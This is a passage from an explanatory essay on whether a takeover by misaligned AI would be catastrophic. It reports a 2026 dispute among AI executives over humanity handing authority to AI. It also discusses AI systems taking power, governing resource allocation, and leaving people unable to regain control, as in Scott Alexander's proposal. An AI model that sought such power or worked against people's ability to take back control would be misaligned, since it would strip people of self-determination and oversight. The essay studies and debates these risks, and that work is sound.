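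Informed consent to disempowerment would be hard to get. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that within 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). If he is right, they won't be able to judge what they are agreeing to. Their descendants couldn't agree at all, so a choice those descendants can change is easier to justify than a permanent one.

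Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction, and humanity's, once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo replies that it is unclear how anyone could establish this. Alexander's proposal isn't a counterexample to premise 6, because a fully aligned AI wouldn't have taken power through misalignment. But if people were wrong about its alignment, they would have handed the world to a misaligned AI.

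### The dispute over "handover"

In October 2026, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized what he calls a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. He told an audience at Harvard that insiders accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

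*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, Axios, 25 November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that society should not accept a handover, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

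Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. According to Castro, he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, explains that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it is often desirable to let AI do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

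Others disagree about how to read Amodei. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds that the reply matches Amodei's earlier public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover. Williams also thinks other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

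Amodei's distinction is clear for a car but less clear for an economy. In a 2024 essay, he described one possible future in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. These systems would not only perform the task of calculating payments but also decide who deserves them, which looks a lot like governing. People can also hand over a series of tasks and then find that they can't take back control, as in the earlier hospital example.

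Mowshowitz thinks the companies have no stable alternative to a handover, even though they know people don't want one. The only option he considers less bad is not to build superintelligent AI at all. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues instead for continuing to build AI within the capability limits that Altman and Brockman proposed.

The dispute shows how the two meanings of "intended" differ. It isn't about premise 6 itself, since none of the executives defended a takeover by misaligned AI. Carlsmith's argument covers power-seeking that an AI's makers didn't intend. If a few hundred people at a company deliberately built an AI to run the world, and it did, they would have intended its power but imposed it on eight billion others. Carlsmith's six premises wouldn't cover that case, but his reason for caring about choice would still apply to it.

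### Facts and values

Most disagreements about premise 6 involve both facts and ethics, and better evidence about AI could settle only the factual part.

| Disagreement | Factual part | Ethical part |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI goals converge on good ones? | What goals AI systems develop as they become more capable | Whether any goals are right for everyone |
| Would a victorious AI be only slightly misaligned? | Whether people can recognize and stop the worst systems | How bad it is to lose things like culture |
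| Would people survive? | What sparing them costs and whether the AI cares | How much survival is worth if most of the future is lost |
| Could AI successors make up for the loss? | Whether they are conscious and how their lives go | Whether their welfare can replace people's |
| Does it matter who chose? | Whether people understood and agreed | Whether consent matters apart from its results |

A single probability for premise 6 combines uncertainty about the AI systems' goals with uncertainty about ethics. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the systems would have goals unrelated to human values, and 90% sure that a future shaped by such goals would be nearly worthless. If they ignore other routes to catastrophe, they should give premise 6 a probability of 81%. Conclusive evidence that the systems would have such goals could raise this to 90%, but only a change in their ethical views could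 raise it further.
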